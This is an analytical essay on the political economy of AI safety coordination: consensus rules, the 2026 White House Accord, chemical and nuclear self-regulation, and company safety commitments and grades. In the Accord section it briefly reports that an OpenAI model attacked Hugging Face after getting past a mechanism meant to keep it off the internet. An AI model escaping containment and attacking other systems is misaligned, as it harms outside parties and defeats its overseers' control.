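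Both sides cite Europe, which has stricter AI rules than the United States and fewer leading developers. Critics take this as a warning, but it is weak evidence that safety rules cause a country to fall behind. Europe was already behind when the AI Act became law in 2024, and Draghi's report also blamed scarce investment and fragmented markets.

Mowshowitz, summarising Amodei's answer, agrees that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as export controls on AI chips, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. That argument works well for testing, audits and short delays. It is less convincing for a lasting limit on speed, which Amodei also proposes, because even a large lead eventually runs out if only one side slows down. Amodei's plan therefore includes seeking coordination with China on AI safety, and China would have to agree to the terms.

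## Agreement by consensus: why joint decisions stay close to the least willing party

No legislature can limit the pace of AI development in both the United States and China, so a joint limit would need the consent of both governments. Most agreements between countries require every party's consent, as do voluntary agreements between companies. A party that wants weak terms can therefore keep them weak for everyone by refusing to sign anything stronger.

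### Underdal's law

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal stated this as a law in 1980, in a book about managing fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. He called it the law of the least ambitious program. If an agreement needs every significant party, and the parties judge it "only on its own merits", it will contain only what the least enthusiastic of them accepts. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, set out the three assumptions behind it:

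- A decision needs the consent of every state it applies to.
- Governments choose by comparing the consequences they expect from each option.
- Each government cares only about its own gains and losses.

Underdal accepted that arguments, payments or political pressure sometimes win over a reluctant party, but he thought international politics usually favoured whoever opposed new action. In 1998 he narrowed the law to "pivotal" parties, those the agreement cannot do without, since only they have a veto in practice. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took effect even though the United States had rejected it.

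Two other political scientists developed similar theories with a different prediction. George Tsebelis defined a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding veto players never makes change easier, and wider disagreement among them makes it harder. A veto player that also controls the agenda can choose the change it likes best from those the others would accept.

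Fritz Scharpf described a "joint-decision trap" in West German federalism and in the European Community of the 1980s, where central decisions needed the unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement of member governments. An outdated policy could therefore survive as long as one government still preferred it, and the others might no longer have the power to act alone.

In Tsebelis's and Scharpf's accounts, consensus favors the status quo, whether strict or lax, while in Underdal's it favors the weakest proposal. These accounts usually lead to the same prediction in international AI policy, where few common rules exist. Their predictions would differ if a strict rule were already in force and some governments wanted to weaken it.

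### Five parties and one standard

In a hypothetical example, five parties negotiate a common share of research effort to devote to safety. A wants 30 per cent, B 25, C 20, D 15 and E 5. Without a deal, each devotes 3 per cent. Each party dislikes a level in proportion to how far it is from the one that party wants.

| How they decide | Level agreed | Parties bound |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3 | None |
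| Unanimity | 5 to 7 | All five |
| Majority vote that binds everyone | 20 | All five |
| A, B, C and D alone, at their smallest proposal | 15 | Four |

No deal leaves E 2 points from the level it wants, which is 5. A level of 7 is also 2 points away, so E accepts 7 but nothing higher. Nobody wants less than 5, so a unanimous agreement will fall between 5 and 7, depending on how well E bargains. E may have to accept more than it wanted, but the other four get less than half of what they wanted.

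Under majority rule the result is 20, because A, B and C prefer it to anything lower, and C, D and E prefer it to anything higher. But E is then 15 points from the level it wants and would rather have no deal. Majority rule requires parties to agree in advance to accept losing a vote, which governments have seldom done on national security.

The four keener parties could go ahead without E. If their smallest proposal sets the level, a rule economists have tested in laboratory experiments, they reach 15 per cent while E stays at 3. The average across all five is then 12.6 per cent, compared with at most 7 under unanimity. Which arrangement makes the public safer depends on how the efforts combine. If they add up, the coalition of four gives much more protection. But with a weakest-link risk, the lowest effort determines how well the public is protected, so a unanimous 7 per cent would be better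 than leaving E at 3.

### Four limits on the law

Hovi and Sprinz argue that the law applies less widely than many people suppose, partly because not every international body requires unanimity. In a database of international environmental agreements that they cite, unanimity or consensus accounts for only 47 per cent of the formal decision rules but 79 per cent of those used in practice. This suggests that governments often seek consensus even where they could vote.

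Majority voting can make a large difference. In the late 1980s, European Community members who wanted catalytic converters in cars could not get unanimous agreement on small cars. An ambitious policy became possible after the Community switched to majority voting.

The law also depends on the reversion point, which is what happens if negotiators fail to agree. Underdal assumed that each government would then go its own way, but often an existing rule stays in force, and unanimity then protects it. Suppose the five parties had already fixed the safety share at 12 per cent. E would like to cut it to 5, but any of the other four could veto the cut, just as E could veto an increase.

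Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the United Nations sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the sanctions at the start but, once they were in force, could also keep them in place by vetoing their removal. An AI treaty with no expiry date would be protected in the same way, unless members could easily withdraw. If the treaty needed unanimous renewal every year, the least willing member would have a new chance to veto it each time.

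The least ambitious proposal can therefore fail under unanimity, because it may involve doing less than the parties already do. At a European Union conference in 1996–97, Britain led an attempt to limit the effects of the European Court of Justice's decisions. The proposals failed because they needed everyone's consent, so the unanimity rule kept the court from being weakened.

The order of voting can also matter. Suppose that the five parties, still at 3 per cent, will vote on proposals for 5 and 6 per cent and then stop. If they vote on 6 first, E vetoes it, knowing that the others will accept 5 rather than stay at 3. If they vote on 5 first, one of the others vetoes it, knowing that E will accept 6 rather than stay at 3. A chair can therefore get 6 by holding the vote on 5 first, but only if nobody can add another vote or credibly threaten to walk out. Even then, no voting order can get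 E to accept more than 7, so choosing the order is a weak remedy when the least willing party wants very little.

### Changing what the least willing party will accept

A side payment can raise that limit. At 15 per cent, E would be 10 points from the level it wants, compared with 2 if there were no deal, so it would need compensation worth 8 points. Each of the other four would gain 8 points if the level rose from 7 to 15 per cent. If a point is worth the same to everyone, each could pay E 2 points and still gain 6. However, they would have to stop one another from free riding on the payment, and D might pretend to want only 5 per cent to receive one.

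Payments can sometimes help win over a holdout even when they go to its allies. Hovi and Sprinz recount that Britain was the least ambitious government in the 1980s European talks on pollution from large power plants and factories. Other members compensated Britain's allies, which left Britain isolated, and it eventually made concessions. A country may be much less willing to block an agreement alone than as one of several objectors.

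Linking issues works in a similar way. If E badly wanted access to advanced chips, the others could offer chips and the safety standard as a single package. Underdal's law would no longer apply, because E would judge the package as a whole. But a dispute about chips could then sink the safety agreement too.

A worse reversion point also makes a reluctant party more flexible. If failure to agree would cut every party's safety share to 1 per cent instead of 3, E would accept anything up to 9. Creating that danger on purpose would be reckless, but governments could learn from an accident that having no deal is worse than they had thought. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that lasting AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when the political damage from inaction clearly outweighs the burdens of coordination.

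The parties can also accept different duties. If E spends 7 per cent and the other four spend 15, the average is 13.4 per cent and all five parties are in the agreement. The other four may object if E's lower spending gives it a competitive advantage. This arrangement also protects no better against a weakest-link risk than a uniform 7 per cent would.

### Why high compliance can mislead

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may comply with treaties because most treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. They therefore warned against judging agreements by how well the parties keep them. Their paper, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, responded to scholars who had observed that states generally comply even though punishment is rare, and had concluded that enforcement matters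 little. The paper called the size of the change an agreement requires its depth. Deeper agreements create a greater temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

A compliance rate can be misleading, as the five parties show. If they agree on 7 per cent and all comply, average spending is 7 per cent. An agreement to spend 3 per cent would also get perfect compliance, but it would change nothing. If they agree on 20 per cent and E stays at 3, compliance is only 80 per cent, but average spending is 16.6 per cent.

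Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the parties would have done without the agreement. Their conduct just before they signed is a useful first estimate of that. It understates the depth if they were about to relax their standards, and overstates it if they were already planning to improve.

### Summit declarations and the United Nations

International AI summits have produced texts that many governments could sign. The declaration from the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 gave that danger much less attention and focused on making AI inclusive and sustainable. About 60 countries endorsed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not. A year later, all four were among the more than 80 countries that endorsed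 the New Delhi summit's declaration, which described voluntary initiatives.

New Delhi fits Underdal's law fairly well, since its broad support came without binding duties. Paris fits less well, because its text was modest and two important governments still did not support it. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Underdal's law ranks proposals on a single scale from less to more ambitious, but real texts cover several subjects, and a government can refuse a text that is too weak on the subject it cares about most.

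In a lowest common denominator outcome, most participants wanted a stronger agreement than they got, but it is unclear whether most governments at these summits wanted binding safety rules. According to Chatham House, many developing countries care more about access to AI infrastructure than about strict governance, while the EU and Britain have moved towards competitiveness and investment. If most governments wanted little, the declarations may reflect their wishes quite accurately.

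The think tank Chatham House sees the same danger in the UN, whose consensus process risks watering down texts to win broad support. Critics have already made this criticism of the 2024 Summit of the Future and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments adopted there. Chatham House still credits such texts with showing a willingness to talk and making later cooperation easier.

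The UN General Assembly can decide most matters by simple majority, without consensus. In February 2026 it approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. American opposition could not prevent this because the panel only gives advice. That opposition would matter much more for a limit on training AI models, which would achieve little without the United States because many of the leading developers work there.

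Such a limit would need the agreement of both the United States and China, and their objections differ. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. A text that satisfied both would therefore have neither binding limits nor intrusive inspections. When objections differ like this, consensus can produce a weaker agreement than any one party's objections would require.

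### The White House Accord

Six American companies should find it easier to agree, since they share a government and face much the same risks. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Trump published the accord, which has one page of terms and one page of signatures, on his social network, Truth Social.

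Trump signed the accord, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed instead of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

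Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and summarises the terms. Each company undertakes to have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
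3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The text's strongest statement on legislation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

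Some of the signatories had publicly asked for much more. Two weeks earlier, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said AI development needed to slow down. Amodei, the keenest of the signatories, had published a three-step plan for slowing it. The Accord, however, sets no limit on the speed of development. Basu describes the text as deliberately light-touch and reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

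The warning about shallow agreements applies to the Accord because the six companies had already adopted several of its practices, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Perfect compliance with those parts would therefore be weak evidence that the Accord had changed anything. The audits and board committees could still make a difference at any company that didn't already have them. Existing controls also have room for improvement. For example, Deutscher notes that the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

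### What the drafting history could settle

The gap between Amodei's requests and the Accord looks like an example of Underdal's law, but the final text alone isn't enough to establish that. At least three other explanations are possible.

Whoever wrote the first draft may have decided most of the content. Stan relays reports that Zuckerberg proposed the Accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. If the reports are right, the text may show what Zuckerberg preferred rather than the most that he or anyone else would have accepted. Tsebelis's theory predicts this advantage for a veto player who controls the agenda. In the five-party example, E might propose 5 per cent and get it, although E would have accepted 7.

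The least willing party may also have been the government. According to Mascellino, Trump had resisted calls for new AI safety rules and wanted the companies to police themselves. Six companies could sign a stricter agreement without the president, but it would not be a White House accord. If Trump's signature was the essential one, we can learn little from the modest terms about how much the companies would have accepted from each other.

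Or the companies may have wanted terms only slightly stronger than those they signed. A chief executive who calls for a general slowdown may sincerely want one and still prefer light terms without a guarantee that rivals will comply.

The absence of Microsoft and Amazon is equally hard to interpret. If they refused because the terms were too strict, the Accord was more demanding than the least willing companies at the meeting would accept, and its supporters went ahead without them, as A, B, C and D do without E. If nobody asked them to sign, their absence is not evidence that the terms were strict. Earlier drafts, with a record of who removed which terms and why, would help to decide between these explanations.

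### Can a modest text deepen?

A weak first agreement may be worth having if it leads to a stronger one. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which required no specific cuts in the chemicals that damage it, but was followed two years later by the Montreal Protocol, which did. The Convention had set up a continuing process. Hovi and Sprinz note that a three-fourths majority can amend the Convention if efforts to reach consensus fail, though an amendment binds only the countries that accept it.

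The Accord has some of the same potential. Regular meetings could turn general promises into detailed standards, and outside auditors could find problems that change what the companies are willing to accept. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) regards the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, although it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. There is also some evidence that incidents can affect the wording, as Mascellino links the clause about models hacking other systems to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

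Meetings alone won't change the position of a party whose preferences stay the same. If the five parties agree on 7 per cent and that becomes the new reversion point, E will veto any increase. But suppose an accident persuades E that 12 per cent would be best. The existing level is then 5 points below the one E wants, so E will accept anything up to 17 per cent, which is 5 points above it. An existing agreement might help the parties respond quickly, but the change in E's view makes the higher level possible.

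A modest text can also make a stronger one less likely if it makes the problem look solved. Basu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the Accord as having finished the job. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the Accord to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that within a week Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice-president and treasury secretary among its members. The force could eventually press the companies for more, but creating it did not add to what they had promised.

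The better test of whether the Accord is deepening will be the standards the companies adopt at their meetings. If they decide by consensus, the least willing of the six will be able to veto each update. A new standard that requires at least one of them to do something burdensome it was not already planning would be good evidence of deepening.

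## Industry self-regulation and the race to the top

A race to the top could raise standards without an agreement, so no reluctant party would have a veto. If one company adopts a better practice, competition for staff, customers and public approval would push its rivals to do the same. Amodei presents this as the reasoning behind Anthropic, arguing that a careful company at the frontier can make its rivals' models safer as well as its own.

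### How one company's example might spread

Amodei describes several ways for a good practice to spread. Anthropic can publish safety techniques for rivals to copy. It can also publish detailed analyses of its models' risks, which help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices can attract talented recruits, which gives companies that lose those recruits a reason to adopt the same practices. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure. Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they need no central direction, and he thinks people underestimate them.

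Copying is the easiest of these to check. If a rival adopts a technique soon after Anthropic publishes it, and cites the publication, the rival probably got the idea from Anthropic. It is harder to know whether it would soon have developed something similar anyway. A technique that also makes the product more reliable would probably spread even if nobody cared about safety.

Amodei's own evidence is mainly about recruits. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks those who accept an offer to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But they may not go on to adopt it, and this is one employer's account of its competitors. Better evidence would be a rival's hiring records showing that it lost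 candidates over a practice, adopted it, and then lost fewer.

Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then be misled about what recruits care about. An anonymous survey of people who had chosen between the companies could test this.

If customers reward safety, a company with stronger safeguards should win business from a rival whose model is equally capable and costs the same. If published risk analyses improve public oversight, there should be cases of regulators using them to ask better questions or write better rules.

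### Running two races at once

The main objection to leading by example is that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension", because being ahead also gives a company more influence over its rivals. He replies that Anthropic's record supports the strategy despite many mistakes, since the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission.

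Such sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety first, but they do not show how much faster its rivals moved because they had to compete with it. The strategy lowers total risk only if Anthropic's example improves safety more than the extra speed reduces it. In Armstrong's model, with enmity at 0.5, a careful newcomer that cuts the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.15 lowers the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.3. The newcomer's example would have to raise safety by more than 0.1 to leave the world better off.

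Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because even Anthropic's practices are, in his view, "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that a race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argues from this that Anthropic could stay in second place, keep some of its influence and put less pressure on the leader. This is a good argument against trying to be first, but it doesn't settle whether a careful company should compete at all, since a close second also adds to the pressure.

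### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies have a much longer record of trying to improve one another without formal penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most of the public did not distinguish between companies. The main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in the late 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care.

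Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep working on reducing waste, for example, but not to reach any particular level. A company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

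The programme therefore depended on forces much like those in Amodei's argument. Companies would learn from each other's methods, absorb new norms and embarrass the laggards. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether these forces were enough, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

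King and Lenox used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which facilities report their emissions, and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. A pound of a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic could count as much as 5,000 pounds of a relatively harmless one. They then estimated how much each facility would emit given its size and branch of the industry, and compared this with what it reported.

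Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members improved relative to their sectors more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This test relies on firms that joined or left during the period, so it provides little evidence about firms that were members throughout. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster than other firms.

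The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after the programme began, while members continued at about their previous rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it. Tougher regulation could also explain these figures, or members may have already made the easiest cuts.

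Later research found a larger difference in pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of firm that chose to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by an average of 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing about four years of progress.

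The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Their main estimate, in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), is that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66. Both results suggest that the programme reduced accidents, but the reduction could be large or modest.

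One plausible reason for the contrast is that an accident can wreck a company's own plant and injure its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A company therefore has a selfish reason to copy its rivals' methods for preventing accidents. AI developers likewise have more reason to copy safeguards that protect their own customers than those that protect outsiders.

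Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem instead of solving it.

### What outside certification added

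By 2002 the law required much of what Responsible Care covered. According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, the share of the programme that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87 per cent in 1988 to 25 per cent in 2002, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside auditor.

This produced no measurable improvement. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other plants before and after the change, using 1996–2010 data on 821 plants. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over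 the same period.

The likely explanation is what the auditors checked. Certification requires a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but does not set a level of emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, an early draft of the emissions study). An auditor could therefore approve a well-run system at a plant that polluted heavily. The outside audits in the White House Accord could have the same weakness if auditors check that a developer has controls and follows them, but don't test whether the controls stop a capable model from doing harm.

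### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

The best-known success story in industry self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. American nuclear utilities founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, to set standards and inspect their plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes in detail how safety changed afterwards and considers the self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' belief that a serious accident at one plant could ruin them all.

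The institute's inspection teams combine its own staff with experienced people from other utilities. Its reports are confidential, which makes it easier for a plant to be frank. But slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, list serious consequences for a plant that does badly:

- Its rating affects the price and extent of its insurance.
- The institute can take unresolved problems to the company's board, and the pressure can lead to a change of leadership.
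- It can also lead to the plant shutting down.

Chief executives also face pressure from their peers. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual closed session where they see every plant ranked from best to worst, so executives with low-ranked plants have to face peers whose businesses those plants endanger.

Some members resisted the institute during its first five years, but after a review by senior executives, the industry gave it more authority. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", also kept its legal powers over every plant. King and Lenox recount that the institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

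The evidence that the institute caused the improvement is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care. Every American nuclear utility joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, and government rules were changing at the same time. Much of the praise also comes from insiders such as James Ellis, a retired admiral who was running the institute when he praised it. He attributed its success to the engagement of chief executives, numerical grades, insurance rates, and independence from both members and the regulator.

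Critics doubted that the regulator was a convincing threat. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the American watchdog group POGO, accuses the commission of giving in to the industry. It quotes a commissioner who complained in 1985 that no other agency had been "so eager to stymie its own ability" to do its job. If POGO was right, pressure from insurers and fellow executives may have mattered more than the threat of government action. A weak regulator may also have let the industry do less than it should have.

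After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered the institute as a model for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chair, William Reilly, thought such a body could work if it was "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). King similarly wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use the threat of regulation, or pressure from campaigning groups, to discipline their members, and that they also need clear and impartial checks.

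### Which conditions frontier AI shares

| Condition | Responsible Care | Nuclear institute | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 130 to 160 members | Fewer | A handful |
| Competition among them | Ordinary | Limited by regulation | Intense |
| Who checks | Members, then outside auditors | Institute staff and peers | Mostly the developers, with some outside evaluators |
| Cost of a bad result | Mainly embarrassment | Dearer insurance, pressure on the board, possible shutdown | Mainly bad publicity |
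| Regulator that can stop operations | Not for breaking the codes | Yes | In the EU, but no federal equivalent in the US |

Frontier developers, like the nuclear utilities, have the advantage of being few enough to know one another's work. They also have some common interest in avoiding a disaster that would turn the public against AI. But the utilities faced less competition than AI developers do and could not easily win a rival's customers after an accident.

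AI developers have a commercial reason to help prevent an accident at a rival only if the accident would cost them more, through public distrust and new rules, than they would gain in new customers. Suppose an accident at one developer costs each of its rivals 10 but brings each of them new customers worth 4. Each rival loses 6 and has a reason to help prevent the accident. If the new customers are worth 15, each rival gains 5 and has no such reason.

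Competition also makes peer inspection harder. A nuclear engineer could visit another company's plant without learning how to take its customers, but an engineer from a rival AI company might learn how to build a better model. Independent evaluators partly avoid this problem. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, after promising in the autumn of 2026 to do so regardless of what its rivals did. This will be a useful test of his theory. The clearest confirmation would be if rivals granted equally deep access without being legally required to.

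It would also be hard to repeat King and Lenox's study for AI. They could measure emissions from thousands of facilities because the law required companies to report them, and they noted that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. State laws on reporting AI incidents will provide some data, but a developer can go years without a catastrophe even if its precautions are poor. So evaluators will have to count accidents and also measure how well safeguards resist attack.

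### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting on risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave each company a point for every indicator it had met, judging by the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024.

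The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, while Apple scored 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The forum's members are among the largest developers, and the commitments suited them better than they suited companies that mostly use other firms' models, so the gap does not establish that joining the forum improves a company's conduct.

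The scores varied even more by subject. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.

These figures measure disclosure, so they probably understate what companies did in private. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish evidence. But a company that earned a point for an indicator might have done the same thing without the commitment. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and had no system for monitoring whether companies carried them out.

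### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that did spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

That left eight of the 20 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing of the kind, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The deadline had been the Paris summit of February 2025.

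Anthropic's example plausibly explains the early frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but METR had proposed the idea before Anthropic adopted it. The other nine frameworks came after the promise at Seoul, so governments deserve some of the credit. A race to the top may have produced a model document that governments then helped to spread.

Companies adopted the format of these frameworks more consistently than the contents. Freshfields, a law firm, summarises the Seoul commitments as requiring each company to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. METR found that all 12 frameworks described safeguards for deployment, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Only eight gave conditions for halting development, which is the commitment a company would lose the most by keeping.

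### Grades for the industry in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is meant to create a race to the top by making companies' safety practices easy to compare. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute campaigns for action on catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

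| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

If competition were raising standards across the industry, the companies with the lowest grades should have been catching up. Of the eight companies with earlier grades, only Meta improved, while four received lower grades and three stayed the same. Two editions are too few to establish a trend, and the reviewers may have expected more as models became more capable. The grades also depend on what companies disclose. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users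 can add their own safeguards.

The reviewers' most damaging finding was that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Rivals can copy a relaxed standard as easily as a strict one, and relaxing a standard may save a company money.

Publicity may still have some effect. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. Five of the nine companies completed it, after showing little interest at first. But answering a survey takes little effort, so this is much weaker evidence of a race to the top than an expensive new safeguard would be.

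California now enforces what began as a voluntary practice. SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish a framework and comply with it. But each developer still writes its own framework and can revise it, so the law alone will not bring back the promises to pause.

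## Coalitions, participation thresholds and penalties for outsiders

A government can make a company publish a safety framework and follow it, but nobody can make a government join a treaty or stop it from leaving one. Treaties therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning each party must find it in its own interest to join and to stay. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, criticizes negotiators for too often settling targets before they think about participation. His example is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, whose negotiators worked hard on emission limits but gave little thought to keeping countries in. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

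### Why a coalition stops at three

In the ten-developer example, each developer that adopts a safeguard lowers its own payoff by 4 and raises every developer's payoff by 1.5, including its own. Suppose some developers form a coalition whose members adopt the safeguard only if they gain from doing so together. With k members, each gets 1.5k − 4. Two members would each lose 1, so they wouldn't adopt it. Three members would each gain 0.5, while each of the seven outsiders would gain 4.5.

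Three is also the size of the largest stable coalition. If one of the three leaves, the other two give up the safeguard, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. But if one of four members leaves, the remaining three still find the safeguard worthwhile, and the leaver's payoff rises from 2 to 4.5. Larger coalitions lose members for the same reason. With a coalition of three, the ten developers gain 33 in total, out of a possible 110. Even this coalition may be slow to form, because every developer would prefer to be one of the seven outsiders.

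The number three depends on the payoffs. If the safeguard were worth only 0.5 to each developer, a coalition would need nine members to be worthwhile, and nine would be stable. The ten developers would then gain 9 out of a possible 10. Cooperation is nearly complete in this case, but only because there is so little to gain from it. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) shows that, depending on the problem, full cooperation can be unsustainable among three countries or sustainable among 200. Barrett calls it depressing that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve the most. Large gains make free riding more tempting, so deterring it takes harsher penalties, which are less credible.

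Standard climate models also predict low participation. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) explains that with one common form of costs and benefits, at most three countries join, however many there are. A country that joins has to cut its emissions further than it otherwise would, and in return the other members take account of the harm it suffers. For a fourth country, that benefit is too small to justify the extra cuts.

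### Making every member indispensable

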